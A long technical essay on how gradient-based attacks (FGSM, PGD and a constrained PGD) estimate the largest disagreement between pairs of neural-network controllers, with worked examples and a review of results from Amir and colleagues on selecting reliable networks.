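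If one start leads to the wrong hill, the obvious remedy is to try others. The starts from which an attack climbs to a particular peak form that peak's basin. In the example, PGD with small steps on L reaches x = −4 from any start between −4 and −1.25. This basin is 2.75 wide in a box that is 8 wide, so a uniformly random start falls in it with probability 34%. Ten independent starts all miss it about 1.5% of the time:

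(1 − 0.34375)^10 ≈ 0.015.

With separate runs for N1 − N2 and N2 − N1, the useful basin extends to x = 2 and covers 75% of the box. Ten starts would then all miss about once in a million attempts. Either way, the starts have to differ, because every run from the middle of the box gives the same result.

Restarts can become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Consider a pair of ten-input networks whose difference is the sum of ten copies of L, one for each input:

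L(x1) + L(x2) + … + L(x10).

ReLU networks can have this difference because L is piecewise linear. Its largest value is 110, with every coordinate at −4. PGD moves each coordinate according to that coordinate's own slope, so it finds the maximum only if all ten start in their own 34% basins. One random start succeeds with probability

0.34375^10 ≈ 0.000023,

or about 2 times in 100,000. An even chance of finding the maximum takes about 30,000 starts. With thirty inputs, as in Aurora, the same construction gives a chance of about one in 80 trillion per start. Splitting the absolute value would not help, because this difference is never negative.

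Random restarts still improve the lower bound quickly. PGD with small steps finds a difference of about 40 when it starts from the middle of the box. A random start gives about 64 on average, and ten random starts have roughly a 60% chance of finding at least 82. A few restarts are well worth running, even when they have almost no chance of finding 110.

This is a deliberately hard case, with a separate two-way choice for every input. In a trained network, the inputs interact and nobody usually knows the number or size of the basins, so a series of failures is hard to interpret. If ten random starts all end on lower peaks, they show at the 95% confidence level only that the best basin fills no more than about 26% of the box, and it could be much smaller.

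### A missed corner in an image classifier

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a case in which PGD failed despite restarts. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, computing ranges for the values in each layer and penalising the network when those ranges allowed a wrong label. They then allowed each of the 784 pixels in one image of an 8 to change by up to 0.1.

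PGD took 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still labelled the worst image PGD found as an 8. An exact solver using a mixed-integer encoding found another image within the same limits that the network labelled as a 2.

To see why PGD had missed the solver's result, Gowal and colleagues plotted the attack's objective on a plane through the original image, PGD's result and the solver's. Over a large part of the allowed region, the gradient led toward PGD's result and away from the solver's, so PGD tended to get stuck at a worse local optimum.

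The plot also suggested a second cause. The solver's image lay in a corner of the allowed region, and PGD can bounce between the edges next to a corner without reaching it if its steps stay too large.

This may seem surprising, since clipping takes FGSM straight to a corner. But FGSM benefits from clipping only when the slopes keep their signs. Suppose that two networks with inputs x and y between 0 and 1 have the difference

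N1 − N2 = 3 + x + y − 3·|x − y|.

This difference is always positive. It forms a narrow ridge along the line x = y and rises to its maximum of 5 at the corner (1, 1). On one side of the ridge the gradient is (−2, 4), and on the other it is (4, −2). From (0.5, 0.3) with plain gradient steps and ε = 0.1, PGD goes through these points:

(0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.7), (0.7, 1), (1, 0.8), (0.8, 1), (1, 0.8), …

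Each step crosses the ridge, and the last two points repeat forever, with a difference of 4.2 at both. Random restarts would not solve the problem, because there is only one hill and almost every start off the line x = y leads to the same cycle. Shorter steps would solve it, since with ε = 0.05 the cycle moves closer to the corner and the difference rises to 4.6.

Failures like the one with the 8 were rare in some of these experiments. For the best network at a limit of 0.1 per pixel, PGD caused errors on 2.11% of the 10,000 test images, and the exact method showed that the true figure was at most 2.23%. PGD therefore missed at most 12 images. For the best network at a limit of 0.3, the figures were 6.12% and 8.05%, so PGD missed at most 193 images. Some of that difference may come from images on which the exact solver ran out of time.

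These counts also overstate PGD's ability to find a maximum, because they treat any wrong label as a success, even if another permitted image would have produced a much larger error. The experiments date from 2018, so they are more useful for showing how PGD can miss an input than for estimating how often current attacks do.

### Results on Aurora

Amir and colleagues tested both attacks on Aurora. They had trained two batches of 16 Aurora networks, a short-training batch with 50-step episodes and a long-training batch with 400-step episodes. For each of the 120 pairs of networks in a batch, they compared the largest difference the attack found with the largest the verifier found.

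| Attack and batch | Matched the verifier | Below the verifier | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, short training | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| PGD, short training | 104 | 16 | 87% |
| FGSM, long training | 111 | 9 | 92.5% |

They did not run PGD on the long-training batch, because FGSM's results there had already been good enough for choosing networks.

Although FGSM uses only one gradient, on 111 pairs in that batch it found a difference as large as any the verifier could find, to within the verifier's precision. One likely explanation is that the difference between two of these networks mostly rises or falls steadily with each input, so the gradient's signs at the middle of the input region lead to the best corner. Amir and colleagues did not test this or explain why FGSM matched the verifier on so many fewer pairs in the short-training batch.

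PGD matched 34 more short-training pairs than FGSM, as would be expected if FGSM often overshot a peak or if some slopes changed sign along the way. It is unclear from the counts why PGD fell short on the other 16. It may have converged to a lower local maximum or stopped beside a valley created by the absolute value, but its steps could also have been too long or too few. Maximizing N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 separately would have tested the valley explanation with little extra compute.

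A "match" is only approximate, because the verifier computed Aurora's PDTs to a precision of 1. Among the short-training networks that the selection procedure eliminated, the average PDT was 20.67 for pairs of good networks and 26.22 for pairs of bad ones, so a difference of 1 is about 4% to 5% of a typical value. The comparison could have missed smaller errors.

The table counts the misses but does not give their size, which would be more informative. A pair counts the same whether PGD finds 24 instead of 25 or only 5. In the 2023 paper, Amir and colleagues wrote that the values from gradient attacks were often "significantly lower" than the verifier's. That description covers all their attacks, including those with output constraints, so it does not show how large the errors on Aurora were.

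It is also unclear whether the attacks used restarts. The 2023 paper mentions "multiple gradient-based searches", which could mean several starts for each pair or the several kinds of attack. The pseudocode for both attacks has a single start, which the text suggests is the middle of the box. If each attack used only that start, the 104 matches imply that most of these pairs are far easier than the sum of ten copies above, where the same start finds 40 out of 110.

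### The missing arithmetic results

In the 2024 paper, Amir and colleagues name both Aurora and the arithmetic networks as cases for FGSM. But their results table has no row for the arithmetic networks, and they describe the comparison as covering only the three control tasks. All the reported evidence on FGSM and PGD without output constraints therefore comes from Aurora.

The arithmetic networks would have been a useful second test, because the middle of their box is probably a poor place to start. Each network learns to add the first two of its ten inputs and ignore the rest. The middle of the box, where all ten inputs are zero, is also the centre of the much narrower training range.

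The networks should agree closely at the starting point. On inputs from the training range, three of the ten had average errors of only 0.03 to 0.06. Tiny training errors would therefore decide which network returned the larger number, and so whether the attack tried to maximize N1 − N2 or N2 − N1. But over the whole box, the average PDT among the eliminated networks was 180 for good pairs and 299 for bad ones.

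The slopes would be nearly equal too, at about 1 for the first two inputs and about 0 for the others. FGSM would subtract one network's slopes from the other's, keep only the signs of the small differences, and use them to choose a corner 1,000 units away in every coordinate. Those signs may be of little use in predicting how the networks behave so far outside the training range. Running the attack separately on N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 would remove the dependence on which output is larger at the start, but sampling slopes from elsewhere would require random starts across the box.

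## Constrained PGD when the outputs are constrained too

For Cartpole and Mountain Car, an input counts only if both networks' outputs have the same sign. Plain PGD does not enforce this condition. On the example pair, it climbs from x = 0 to x = 2, where the networks return 3 and −1. Because these outputs have opposite signs, their difference of 4 is not a lower bound on either c-distance. Amir and colleagues therefore designed a third attack, constrained PGD, which subtracts a penalty from the difference when an input breaks the sign condition.

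### Why clipping no longer works

Clipping works for a box because the limits on one coordinate don't depend on the others. A condition such as N1(x) ≤ 0 limits the output, but an attack can change only the input. To return a point to the allowed region, the attack would have to find the nearest x at which both networks' outputs are at most zero. This is a simple calculation within one linear piece, where the outputs are affine. But the nearest allowed x may lie in another piece, where the networks have different slopes, and no formula gives the right piece in advance.

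Finding that input is much like finding the smallest change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In the comparison by Strong and colleagues, the exact programs often failed to solve that problem within two hours. PGD would have to solve a problem like this after every step.

### A penalty in place of clipping

Constrained PGD still clips x to the box, but it handles the output constraints through the objective. When both outputs must be non-positive, the objective is

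L₋(x, λ) = |N1(x) − N2(x)| − λ1·ReLU(N1(x)) − λ2·ReLU(N2(x)).

The violation ReLU(N1(x)) is the amount by which N1(x) exceeds zero, and it is zero when N1 meets the condition. The Lagrange multipliers λ1 and λ2 are non-negative weights that determine how heavily each violation is penalized. When both outputs must be non-negative, the violations are ReLU(−N1(x)) and ReLU(−N2(x)) instead.

The attack then tries to solve a max-min problem:

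max over x in the box of ( min over λ1, λ2 ≥ 0 of L₋(x, λ) ).

If x meets both conditions, the penalties are zero for any weights, and the inner minimum is the difference between the networks. If x breaks a condition, larger weights lower the objective without limit. The best x is therefore the allowed input with the largest difference, and the max-min value is the c-distance. This reformulation is exact, so any error comes from how the attack solves it.

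Constrained PGD alternates between λ and x for T rounds. Each round has two parts:

1. With x fixed, take T_λ steps of size ε_λ that lower L₋ by changing λ.
2. With λ fixed, take T_x steps of size ε_x that raise L₋ by changing x, and clip x to the box after each step.

The attack returns the x that it reaches at the end of the last round.

### How large the weights become

With x fixed, the slope of L₋ with respect to λ1 is −ReLU(N1(x)), which does not depend on λ1. Every step in the first part of a round therefore adds the same amount, ε_λ·ReLU(N1(x)). The pseudocode also resets λ to zero at the start of every round, so after T_λ steps

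λ1 = K·ReLU(N1(x)), where K = T_λ·ε_λ.

In the exact max-min problem, the weight on a violated constraint would grow without limit. Here the user fixes the weight K before the run, and the penalty is K times the violation. If K is too small, the difference between the networks' outputs outweighs the penalty and x moves away from the allowed region.

A larger K does not solve the problem, because the weight shrinks as the violation does and is close to zero when x is just outside the allowed region. Once x is inside, the weight is exactly zero and the next ascent is plain PGD, which may take x out of the region again. Extra rounds do not help either, because no weight carries over between rounds.

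Updating λ with signed steps would partly fix this weakness. Every violated condition would then have weight K, however small the violation, but its weight would still return to zero as soon as x met the condition.

Another oddity is that the second part of the pseudocode calls the ordinary PGD routine, which starts by setting x to the middle of the box. Read literally, the pseudocode uses the input from the previous round only to compute the weights. The algorithm is the same in the 2023 and 2024 papers. Amir and colleagues released their code, which may differ from the pseudocode, for instance by continuing from the previous x or keeping the old weights. The behaviour described below follows from the pseudocode. In the example, it is the same whether x restarts from the middle or continues from the previous round.

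### The example with both outputs non-positive

Both outputs of the example pair are non-positive only from x = −4/3 to x = −1. On that interval, their largest difference is 1, at x = −1. The attack starts at x = 0, where N1 returns 1 and N2 returns −1. Only N1 breaks the condition, so λ1 = K and λ2 = 0.

At x = 0 the difference and N1 both have slope 1, so the penalised objective has slope 1 − λ1. The search moves left, toward the allowed interval, only if λ1 exceeds 1. The table shows where each round ends after 1,000 plain gradient steps of x with ε_x = 0.03.

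| K | Odd-numbered rounds end | Even-numbered rounds end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | near x = 2 | near x = 2 |
| 0.6 | near x = 2 | near x = −1 |
| 2 | near x = −1 | near x = 2 |
| 10 | at x = −4 | near x = 2 |

With K = 0.3, the search climbs to x = 2. The violation there is 3, so λ1 rises only to about 0.9, and no later round moves left. With K = 0.6, the same violation raises λ1 to about 1.8, which is enough to send the second round to x = −1. But the violation near x = −1 is at most about 0.1, so λ1 falls almost to zero and the third round returns to x = 2.

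With K = 10, the penalty is so steep that x moves left by 0.27 at a time. After several steps back and forth, the search reaches x = −1.26, just past the point where the two networks agree, and the difference now increases to the left. N2 soon violates the condition too, but the weight on its penalty stays at zero until the next round, so the search continues to x = −4.

K = 2 seems to work if T is odd, but a round that ends near x = −1 may still not end on an allowed input. After 34 steps, x repeats this cycle:

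−1.02, −0.90, −0.93, −0.96, −0.99, −1.02, …

Only −1.02 is allowed, and the difference there is 0.92. A run of 1,000 steps ends at −0.90, where N1 returns 0.1 and the difference is 1.1, more than the true maximum of 1. Users of constrained PGD therefore need to check the signs of the outputs before relying on its result.

### The example with both outputs non-negative

On the other allowed interval, from x = 2.5 to x = 4, the largest difference is 3.5, at x = 2.5. At x = 0, only N2 breaks the condition, by 1, so λ2 = K.

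This time the penalty has zero slope at the start for any weight, because N2 is flat from x = −1 to x = 2 and a small move does not change its violation. The search moves right only because the difference rises that way. If the difference rose to the left, no value of K would turn the search around at that point.

Beyond x = 2, N2 rises with slope 2 and the difference falls with slope −1, so the penalised objective has slope 2·λ2 − 1. If λ2 exceeds 0.5, the slope is positive and the search continues to x = 2.5. With K = 2, the first round ends between 2.49 and 2.58. The violation is then tiny or zero, so the second round returns to x = 2.

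The two searches can also need different numbers of rounds. With K = 0.6, the search for non-negative outputs ends near its allowed interval after an odd number of rounds, and the search for non-positive outputs after an even number, so no single T suits both.

### Results on Mountain Car and Cartpole

Amir and colleagues ran constrained PGD on all 120 pairs of networks in each benchmark and compared the results with the verifier's.

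| Benchmark | Matched the verifier | Below the verifier | No outputs of both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| Cartpole | 56 | 61 | 3 |

The last column counts pairs for which the attack did not produce outputs of both signs and so could estimate at most one of the two c-distances.

The attack matched the verifier on 32% of the Mountain Car pairs and 47% of the Cartpole pairs. Excluding the pairs in the last column, where the attack did not find both allowed regions, the shares are 52% and 48%. The two benchmarks therefore differ mainly in how often the attack found both regions. Plain PGD had matched the verifier on 87% of the short-training Aurora pairs, even though Aurora has 30 inputs, compared with 4 for Cartpole and 2 for Mountain Car.

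Some of the matches may be weaker than they look. The PDT on a box is the smaller of the two c-distances, so an error in the larger one often has no effect. In the example, the search for non-negative outputs could report any difference from 1 to 3.5 and the final distance would still be 1. The verifier's limited precision also hides errors. It was 0.5 for Mountain Car, so an attack could be off by a quarter of a typical distance and still seem to match.

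We cannot tell which weakness caused the low values, partly because K is unknown. The search may have stopped at a local maximum inside an allowed region, as plain PGD can, or left the region in the last round and lost a better input found earlier.

### Empty regions and missed regions

In each of the 47 Mountain Car failures, either no input in the box makes both networks return the required sign, or such inputs exist and the attack did not find them.

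When constrained PGD ends at an input that is not allowed, the result does not show whether allowed inputs exist. Suppose the box for the example pair ran only from x = 0 to x = 4. N1 would then be at least 1 everywhere, so no input would meet the requirement that both outputs be non-positive. With K = 0.3, constrained PGD would end near x = 2, as it does on the full box, where allowed inputs exist.

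A verifier can answer the question with one query for an input in the box where y1 ≤ 0 and y2 ≤ 0, with no minimum distance required.

Random sampling had similar trouble. Amir and colleagues ran 1,000 random inputs through every pair, and for over a third of the Mountain Car pairs all the outputs were non-negative. If the samples were independent and uniform over the box, this shows at the 95% confidence level that the region with two negative outputs fills at most about 0.3% of the box:

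1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The region could be that small or empty. The share of pairs is close to the 39% on which the attack failed, and many may be the same pairs, but the papers do not list the pairs.

A few networks could account for most of these failures. Each network belongs to 15 of the 120 pairs, so if three of the sixteen never returned a negative or zero output anywhere in the box, the region would be empty for the 42 pairs that include at least one of them. The 47 failures should therefore not be read as independent tests of the attack.

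With only two inputs, a grid would have been a much better test than 1,000 random points. A grid of 1,000 positions by 1,000 velocities has a million points. Running all sixteen networks on it takes about 19 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a minute, and the same outputs can be used to compare all 120 pairs. The grid could still miss a very thin region, but it would find one that filled 0.3% of the box unless its shape was unusual.

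The c-distance is a maximum over allowed inputs, so it is undefined when the region is empty. The bisection procedure still converges to a distance of zero, because every query about an empty region returns UNSAT and the upper end of the interval keeps falling. When sampling found outputs of only one sign, Amir and colleagues instead estimated the distance from the partial results.

These two conventions can give very different distances for the same pair. On the box from 0 to 4, the example pair has a c-distance of 3.5 for non-negative outputs, and the region for non-positive outputs is empty. Bisection would give a distance of 0, while the partial result would give 3.5. The difference would come from the convention, since neither search would have missed anything.

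Amir and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 pairs had an empty region. Two queries per pair, or 240 in total, would show this for all of Mountain Car, where no query in the study took more than an hour. These results may already exist, because if the study tested a grid of distances starting at 0, as the number of queries suggests, its queries at α = 0 tested whether a region was empty. Every allowed input has a difference of at least 0, so such a query has a solution whenever the region contains any input.

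Until someone checks, the 47 failures are weaker evidence against the attack than the 35 low values, because for each of those 35 pairs the verifier found a difference that the attack missed.

### What the c-distance leaves out

Even a perfect search for the c-distance leaves out the inputs where the two networks' outputs have opposite signs. For the example pair, these inputs fill 77% of the box.

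As an extreme example, suppose N1(x) = x and N2(x) = −x on the box from −4 to 4. Their outputs have opposite signs everywhere except at x = 0, and differ by as much as 8. The outputs are both non-negative only at x = 0, which is also the only point where they are both non-positive. Both c-distances are therefore 0, the best possible score for agreement.

Trained controllers are unlikely to be exact opposites, but a pair that rarely agrees on direction can get a low score for the same reason. Measuring how far two controllers can differ therefore also requires computing the plain difference. This is easier for an attack because the box is the only constraint left. Amir and colleagues report only the c-distance for these two benchmarks, so it is unclear how well plain PGD would have done on them.

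### Repairing the search

Several of the failures in the example have simple remedies, though Amir and colleagues do not report trying them.

The option that takes the least compute is to record the best input found so far, as with plain PGD, but count only allowed inputs. With K = 2, this would return x = −1.02 and its difference of 0.92 no matter when the run stopped. Every reported difference would then be a true lower bound. A smaller step tightens the bound. With ε_x = 0.003, the best allowed input is −1.002 and the difference is 0.992.

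The attack could also begin with a feasibility phase that lowers only the total violation until it reaches zero. If both outputs must be non-positive, the total violation is ReLU(N1(x)) + ReLU(N2(x)). With small steps, this phase reaches the allowed interval from every starting point in the box, and no weight has to exceed a threshold. From x = 0 it takes 34 steps of 0.03. The attack can then increase the difference between the networks, shortening any step that would break a condition.

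When the outputs must be non-negative, the feasibility phase does worse than the penalty. At x = 0 the violation is flat, so the search does not move. From starts to the left of x = −1, it gets stuck at x = −4/3, where lowering one network's violation raises the other's. Only starts to the right of x = 2 succeed. These make up a quarter of the box, so ten random starts would all fail about 6% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use the feasibility phase for some starts and the penalised objective for others.

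The weights need only a small change, which is to carry them over from one round to the next. With K = 0.3, λ1 would be 0.3 in the first round and about 1.2 in the second, because the violation of 3 at x = 2 adds 0.9. In the second round, the search would then move left and reach x = −1. Violations are never negative, so the weight could not fall, and later rounds would stay near the allowed interval.

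Augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, also carry the weights over, but they use a curved penalty. For the condition N1(x) ≤ 0, the penalty is

(1/(2ρ))·[ReLU(λ1 + ρ·N1(x))² − λ1²],

where ρ is a positive number that the user chooses. After each round, λ1 becomes ReLU(λ1 + ρ·N1(x)), so it rises when N1 breaks the condition and can fall when N1 meets it with room to spare.

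With ρ = 1 and λ1 = 0, the example search starts at x = 0, where the slope is zero because the penalty cancels the rise in the difference. The update then raises λ1 to 1. In the second round, the slope between x = −1 and x = 0 is −(x + 1), so the steps shrink as x approaches −1 and the search no longer bounces across the boundary. But it approaches from the forbidden side, so N1 stays slightly above zero. Moving x to −1.001 then gives an allowed input with a difference of 0.996.

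This method still depends on the gradient, so it can still get stuck where the violation is flat, and it still needs random starts. The allowed region can also contain local maxima. A search from x = −1.3, which is allowed, moves left because the absolute difference rises in that direction, and it ends at x = −4/3 with a difference of only 1/3. Maximizing N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 separately would avoid this local maximum.

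### Attacks built for tabular data

Researchers who attack classifiers of tabular data face a related problem. A changed bank or medical record is a useful test only if its entries are still consistent with one another, so the attacks must respect constraints that link several inputs.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced CAPGD, a version of PGD for such constraints. It adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, and adapts the step size during the run, so the user has no parameters to tune. CAPGD produced valid examples more successfully than the other gradient attacks in the comparison. Automatic step sizes would be useful here too, because the example depends so much on K and ε_x.

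The same paper combines CAPGD with a search attack to form CAA. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) identifies the search attack as MOEVA, which pursues several objectives at once, and uses both CAPGD and CAA in its tests. A search that does not follow gradients could try inputs beyond a flat region, such as the one around x = 0 in the example, but it could still miss a very small allowed region, just as random sampling can.

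*CaFA* (2025) comes closer to restoring the clipping step. It learns constraints from the data, attacks the classifier, and then moves invalid results back to the allowed set, using a SAT solver when necessary. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In tests on three datasets, CaFA produced successful, valid attacks more often than several earlier methods, including PGD, MoEvA2 and a constrained version of PGD, while changing the inputs less.

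*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that some methods handle complex constraints but are supported mostly by experiments, while others guarantee valid results but only in narrower settings. It also cites a report that up to 99% of the samples from generative models broke the constraints.

These results are only indirect evidence about Cartpole and Mountain Car. Tabular constraints apply to the input record, so an attack can often check them, or repair an input that violates them, without running the classifier. But a sign condition on the outputs depends on the networks, so a solver that moved an input back to the allowed region would have to account for every ReLU, as a verifier does.

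Calling a verifier after every step would take too much computation, but one call per region could be enough. The 240 queries that would identify the empty Mountain Car regions would also return an allowed starting input for each non-empty one. A gradient attack could then start from that input and keep only allowed steps, which would give every pair with two non-empty regions a valid but possibly loose lower bound.

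## How underestimated differences change which networks are kept

Constrained PGD underestimated the difference for about half of the Cartpole pairs. Amir and colleagues needed the differences to decide which networks to keep, so an underestimate does harm only if it changes that decision, and many underestimates don't.

### Scoring and removing networks

The selection starts with a pool of networks that differ only in the random seed used in training. Each control task has a pool of 16, all of which earned high rewards under training conditions. After computing the PDT of every pair, the procedure repeats three steps:

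1. Give each remaining network a disagreement score, which is its average PDT against the other remaining networks.
2. Stop if the scores are nearly identical or the procedure has reached its limit on rounds.
3. Otherwise, remove the networks with the highest scores.

With k networks left, the score of network i is

DS(Ni) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Ni, Nj),

where the sum runs over the other k − 1 networks. The PDTs stay fixed, but the scores change from round to round because each removal takes some pairs out of the averages.

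To check whether the selection worked, Amir and colleagues simulated every network under the new conditions. They called a controller good if its average reward reached 250 for Cartpole, 90 for Mountain Car or 99 for Aurora. For arithmetic, they trained 50 networks and built a pool from the five most accurate and the five least accurate outside the training range. Leaving out the middling networks made the test easier.

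| Benchmark | Good | Bad | Chance that three random networks are all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 11 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 4 | 39% |
| Aurora, short training | 7 | 9 | 6.3% |
| Aurora, long training | 11 | 5 | 29% |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 8.3% |

### The hypothesis that good networks agree

Amir and colleagues use the name "Karenina hypothesis" for the idea that good networks agree while bad ones vary. The name comes from the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

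The hypothesis can hold even when most of the pool is bad. Eleven of the sixteen Cartpole networks were bad, but they could still score higher than the good ones because they also disagreed with each other. If all eleven had made the same mistake, the five good networks would have looked like the outliers. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure could plausibly make the same mistake.

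Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single right solution. If a few networks learn a different but equally good strategy, their scores rise and the procedure may remove them. Amir and colleagues also say that the approach cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or will generalise. A verifier proves how far two networks can differ, but the idea that networks that agree are better is a hypothesis, and more precise PDTs do not make it more certain.

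The evidence for the hypothesis is still good. In the short-training Aurora pool, for example, the first four networks the procedure removed were the four that performed worst in simulation. The average PDTs of the eliminated networks also fit the hypothesis, since pairs of good networks were closer than pairs of bad ones on every benchmark. The relative gap was widest on long-training Aurora, where the average was 9.32 for good pairs and 25.3 for bad pairs.

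### Three removal rules

Amir and colleagues tried three rules for how many networks to remove in each round:

- PERCENTILE removes the 25% of networks with the highest scores.
- MAX sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between two neighbouring scores and removes every network above the gap.
- COMBINED works out both removals and carries out whichever one removes more networks.

Suppose the scores are 12, 11, 6 and 5. PERCENTILE removes only the network scoring 12. The largest gap is between 11 and 6, so MAX removes the networks scoring 12 and 11, and COMBINED does the same.

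PERCENTILE seems to stop only when it runs out of networks to remove. If it rounds a quarter of the pool down to a whole number, a pool of 16 shrinks to 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3. It stops there because a quarter of 3 is less than one network. This takes seven rounds, the number reported for Cartpole, and every published list of networks kept by PERCENTILE has exactly three members. MAX can always find a largest gap, so it would continue down to a single network unless something else stopped it. Its result therefore depends more on how close the scores must be to count as nearly identical, and the papers don't give that threshold.

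### Selection with the verifier's distances

With the verifier's distances, all three rules ended with only good networks on all five benchmarks. This is unlikely to be luck, because PERCENTILE would have had about one chance in 90,000 of avoiding every bad network if it had picked three at random on each benchmark. The procedure also discarded many good networks; on Mountain Car, PERCENTILE kept three of the twelve.

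Even exact distances did not always eliminate every bad network. Because Mountain Car had so many good networks, Amir and colleagues reran the selection on smaller pools, each containing all four bad networks and some of the good ones. They tried every possible pool of a given size. The table shows the share of pools in which at least one bad network survived.

| Good networks in the pool | Pools tried | PERCENTILE | MAX |
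|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 495 | 15% | 2% |
| 6 | 924 | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 495 | 75% | 24% |
| 2 | 66 | 100% | 53% |

COMBINED did about as well as MAX. The 100% in the last row is a correction, because the published row for PERCENTILE lists no failures. PERCENTILE keeps three networks, and the pool has only two good ones, so it has to keep a bad one. The same row also reports a 54% chance of picking a good network from those kept, which implies that bad networks survived.

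On Mountain Car, selection can fail even with the verifier's distances if the pool is less favourable, so when an attack leads to a bad selection there, the attack may not be the only cause.

### When an underestimate matters

Suppose three good networks, A, B and C, differ from each other by 2, and each differs from a bad network, D, by 10. D's score is (10 + 10 + 10)/3 = 10, and each good network's score is (2 + 2 + 10)/3 ≈ 4.67, so the procedure removes D.

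| Distances the attack finds | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 10 | D |
| All half the true value | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 5 | D |
| 1 for A–D, rest correct | 1.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 7 | D |
| 1 for A–D and B–D, rest correct | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.67 | 4 | C |
| 1 for all of D's pairs, rest correct | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | A, B or C |

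Halving all six distances leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Underestimating only the distances for D's three pairs can reverse the order, so that D is kept, but the errors have to be large. If the attack finds the same distance for each of D's pairs, D still has the highest score as long as that distance is above 2, a fifth of the true value.

In the fourth row, the procedure removes C because the attack measured the distance between C and D correctly. That distance counts equally toward both scores, and D's other two distances are now too low to show which network is the outlier. With C removed, A and B each score 1.5 and D scores 1, so D looks like the best of the three.

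A uniform underestimate can still change which networks are kept if the procedure stops at a fixed score. In the attack runs on Cartpole and short-training Aurora, Amir and colleagues stopped the procedure early once no score exceeded 2. They do not mention such a stop for the verifier's runs. If an attack found only a fifth of every distance in the example, D would score 2 and the others 0.93, so the procedure would stop immediately, with D still in the pool.

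This may have affected Cartpole, where the average PDT among eliminated good pairs was only 4. Some bad networks may have survived there because the scores fell below 2 and stopped the selection too soon, even if the order of the scores was right. Rerunning the selection without the stop would show whether this happened.

### Selection with the attacks' distances

Amir and colleagues combined each attack with each rule, which gave 15 selections. They counted a selection as successful if it kept only good networks.

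| Attack and benchmark | PERCENTILE | MAX | COMBINED |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Aurora short | success | failure | success |
| FGSM, Aurora long | success | success | success |
| PGD, Aurora short | success | failure | success |
| Constrained PGD, Mountain Car | failure | failure | failure |
| Constrained PGD, Cartpole | failure | failure | failure |

Eight of the fifteen selections made with gradient attacks failed. In their 2023 paper, Amir and colleagues write that the attacks selected poor networks "in most cases", which is barely true overall and obscures a sharp difference between the experiments. All six selections with output constraints failed, but only two of the nine on Aurora did, both with MAX.

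The fifteen results come from only five sets of distances, because all three rules use each set. The six failures with output constraints therefore come from two failures of constrained PGD, one on each benchmark.

The Mountain Car failures are also ambiguous. Constrained PGD did not produce outputs of both signs for 47 Mountain Car pairs, and Amir and colleagues marked the benchmark as infeasible for the attack. They published plots of the failed selections on Cartpole and Aurora but none for Mountain Car. They may have recorded three failures because the distances were incomplete rather than because a completed selection kept a bad network. Even if a completed selection did keep a bad network, three networks picked at random would have included one 61% of the time.

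The Cartpole results are clearer evidence against the attack. With the attack, every selection rule kept at least one bad network, and usually more. The networks it kept earned lower average rewards than those selected with the verifier.

### Why 16 wrong distances spoiled one rule

On short-training Aurora, PGD underestimated the distance for 16 of the 120 pairs. Each network's first score averages 15 distances, so one error lowers the scores of both networks in the pair by a fifteenth of its size. If an attack returned 0 instead of 21, each score would drop by only 1.4. If the 16 errors were spread evenly, each network would be affected about twice, and the order might barely change. But the errors could also fall mostly on one network, even on all 15 of its pairs, and lower its score much more. Errors also matter more in later rounds, when each score averages fewer distances. With four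 networks left, each score averages three distances, so the same error of 21 would lower it by 7.

MAX can fail even when the order of the scores is right, because it also depends on the gaps between them. For example, a set of six networks might contain three good ones that differ from each other by 10. Two bad networks, P and Q, differ from every other network by 40. A third bad network, R, differs from each good one by 30, but the attack finds a difference of only 11 for each of those three pairs.

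| Scores | Each good network | R | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distances | 26 | 34 | 40 |
| Attack's distances | 22.2 | 22.6 | 40 |
| Attack's distances, after removing P and Q | 10.3 | 11 | – |

With the correct distances, the largest gap is between 26 and 34, so MAX removes all three bad networks at once. With the attack's distances, the largest gap is between 22.6 and 40, so MAX removes only P and Q. The remaining scores are nearly identical, so the procedure stops and keeps R, the third bad network.

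PERCENTILE removes one network per round from a pool of this size. It removes P and Q in the first two rounds and R in the third, because R's score is still slightly higher than the others'. COMBINED removes P and Q together, and then R, unless the scores are close enough by then for the procedure to stop.

Something similar probably happened on Aurora, but we cannot confirm it because the papers do not list the scores. In at least one round, MAX removed fewer networks than PERCENTILE would have, because otherwise COMBINED would have made the same choices as MAX in every round and kept the same bad network.

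PERCENTILE could also tolerate some errors, because it keeps only three networks and the pool had seven good ones. A bad network could spoil the result only by surviving until the last three. This helps explain why FGSM, which underestimated 50 distances, led to the same three outcomes as PGD, which underestimated 16. The number of wrong distances matters less than which pairs of networks they belong to.

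Neither MAX nor PERCENTILE is safer in general. MAX was the only rule to fail on Aurora with the attacks' distances, but it failed much less often than PERCENTILE on the smaller Mountain Car pools with the verifier's distances.

### A thousand random inputs

Amir and colleagues also ran the selection with PDTs approximated from 1,000 random inputs per benchmark. The table compares the networks that remained, each identified by its number.

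| Benchmark and source of distances | PERCENTILE | MAX | COMBINED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, verifier | 6, 7, 9 | 7, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Cartpole, samples | 6, 7, 9 | 7 | 7, 9 |
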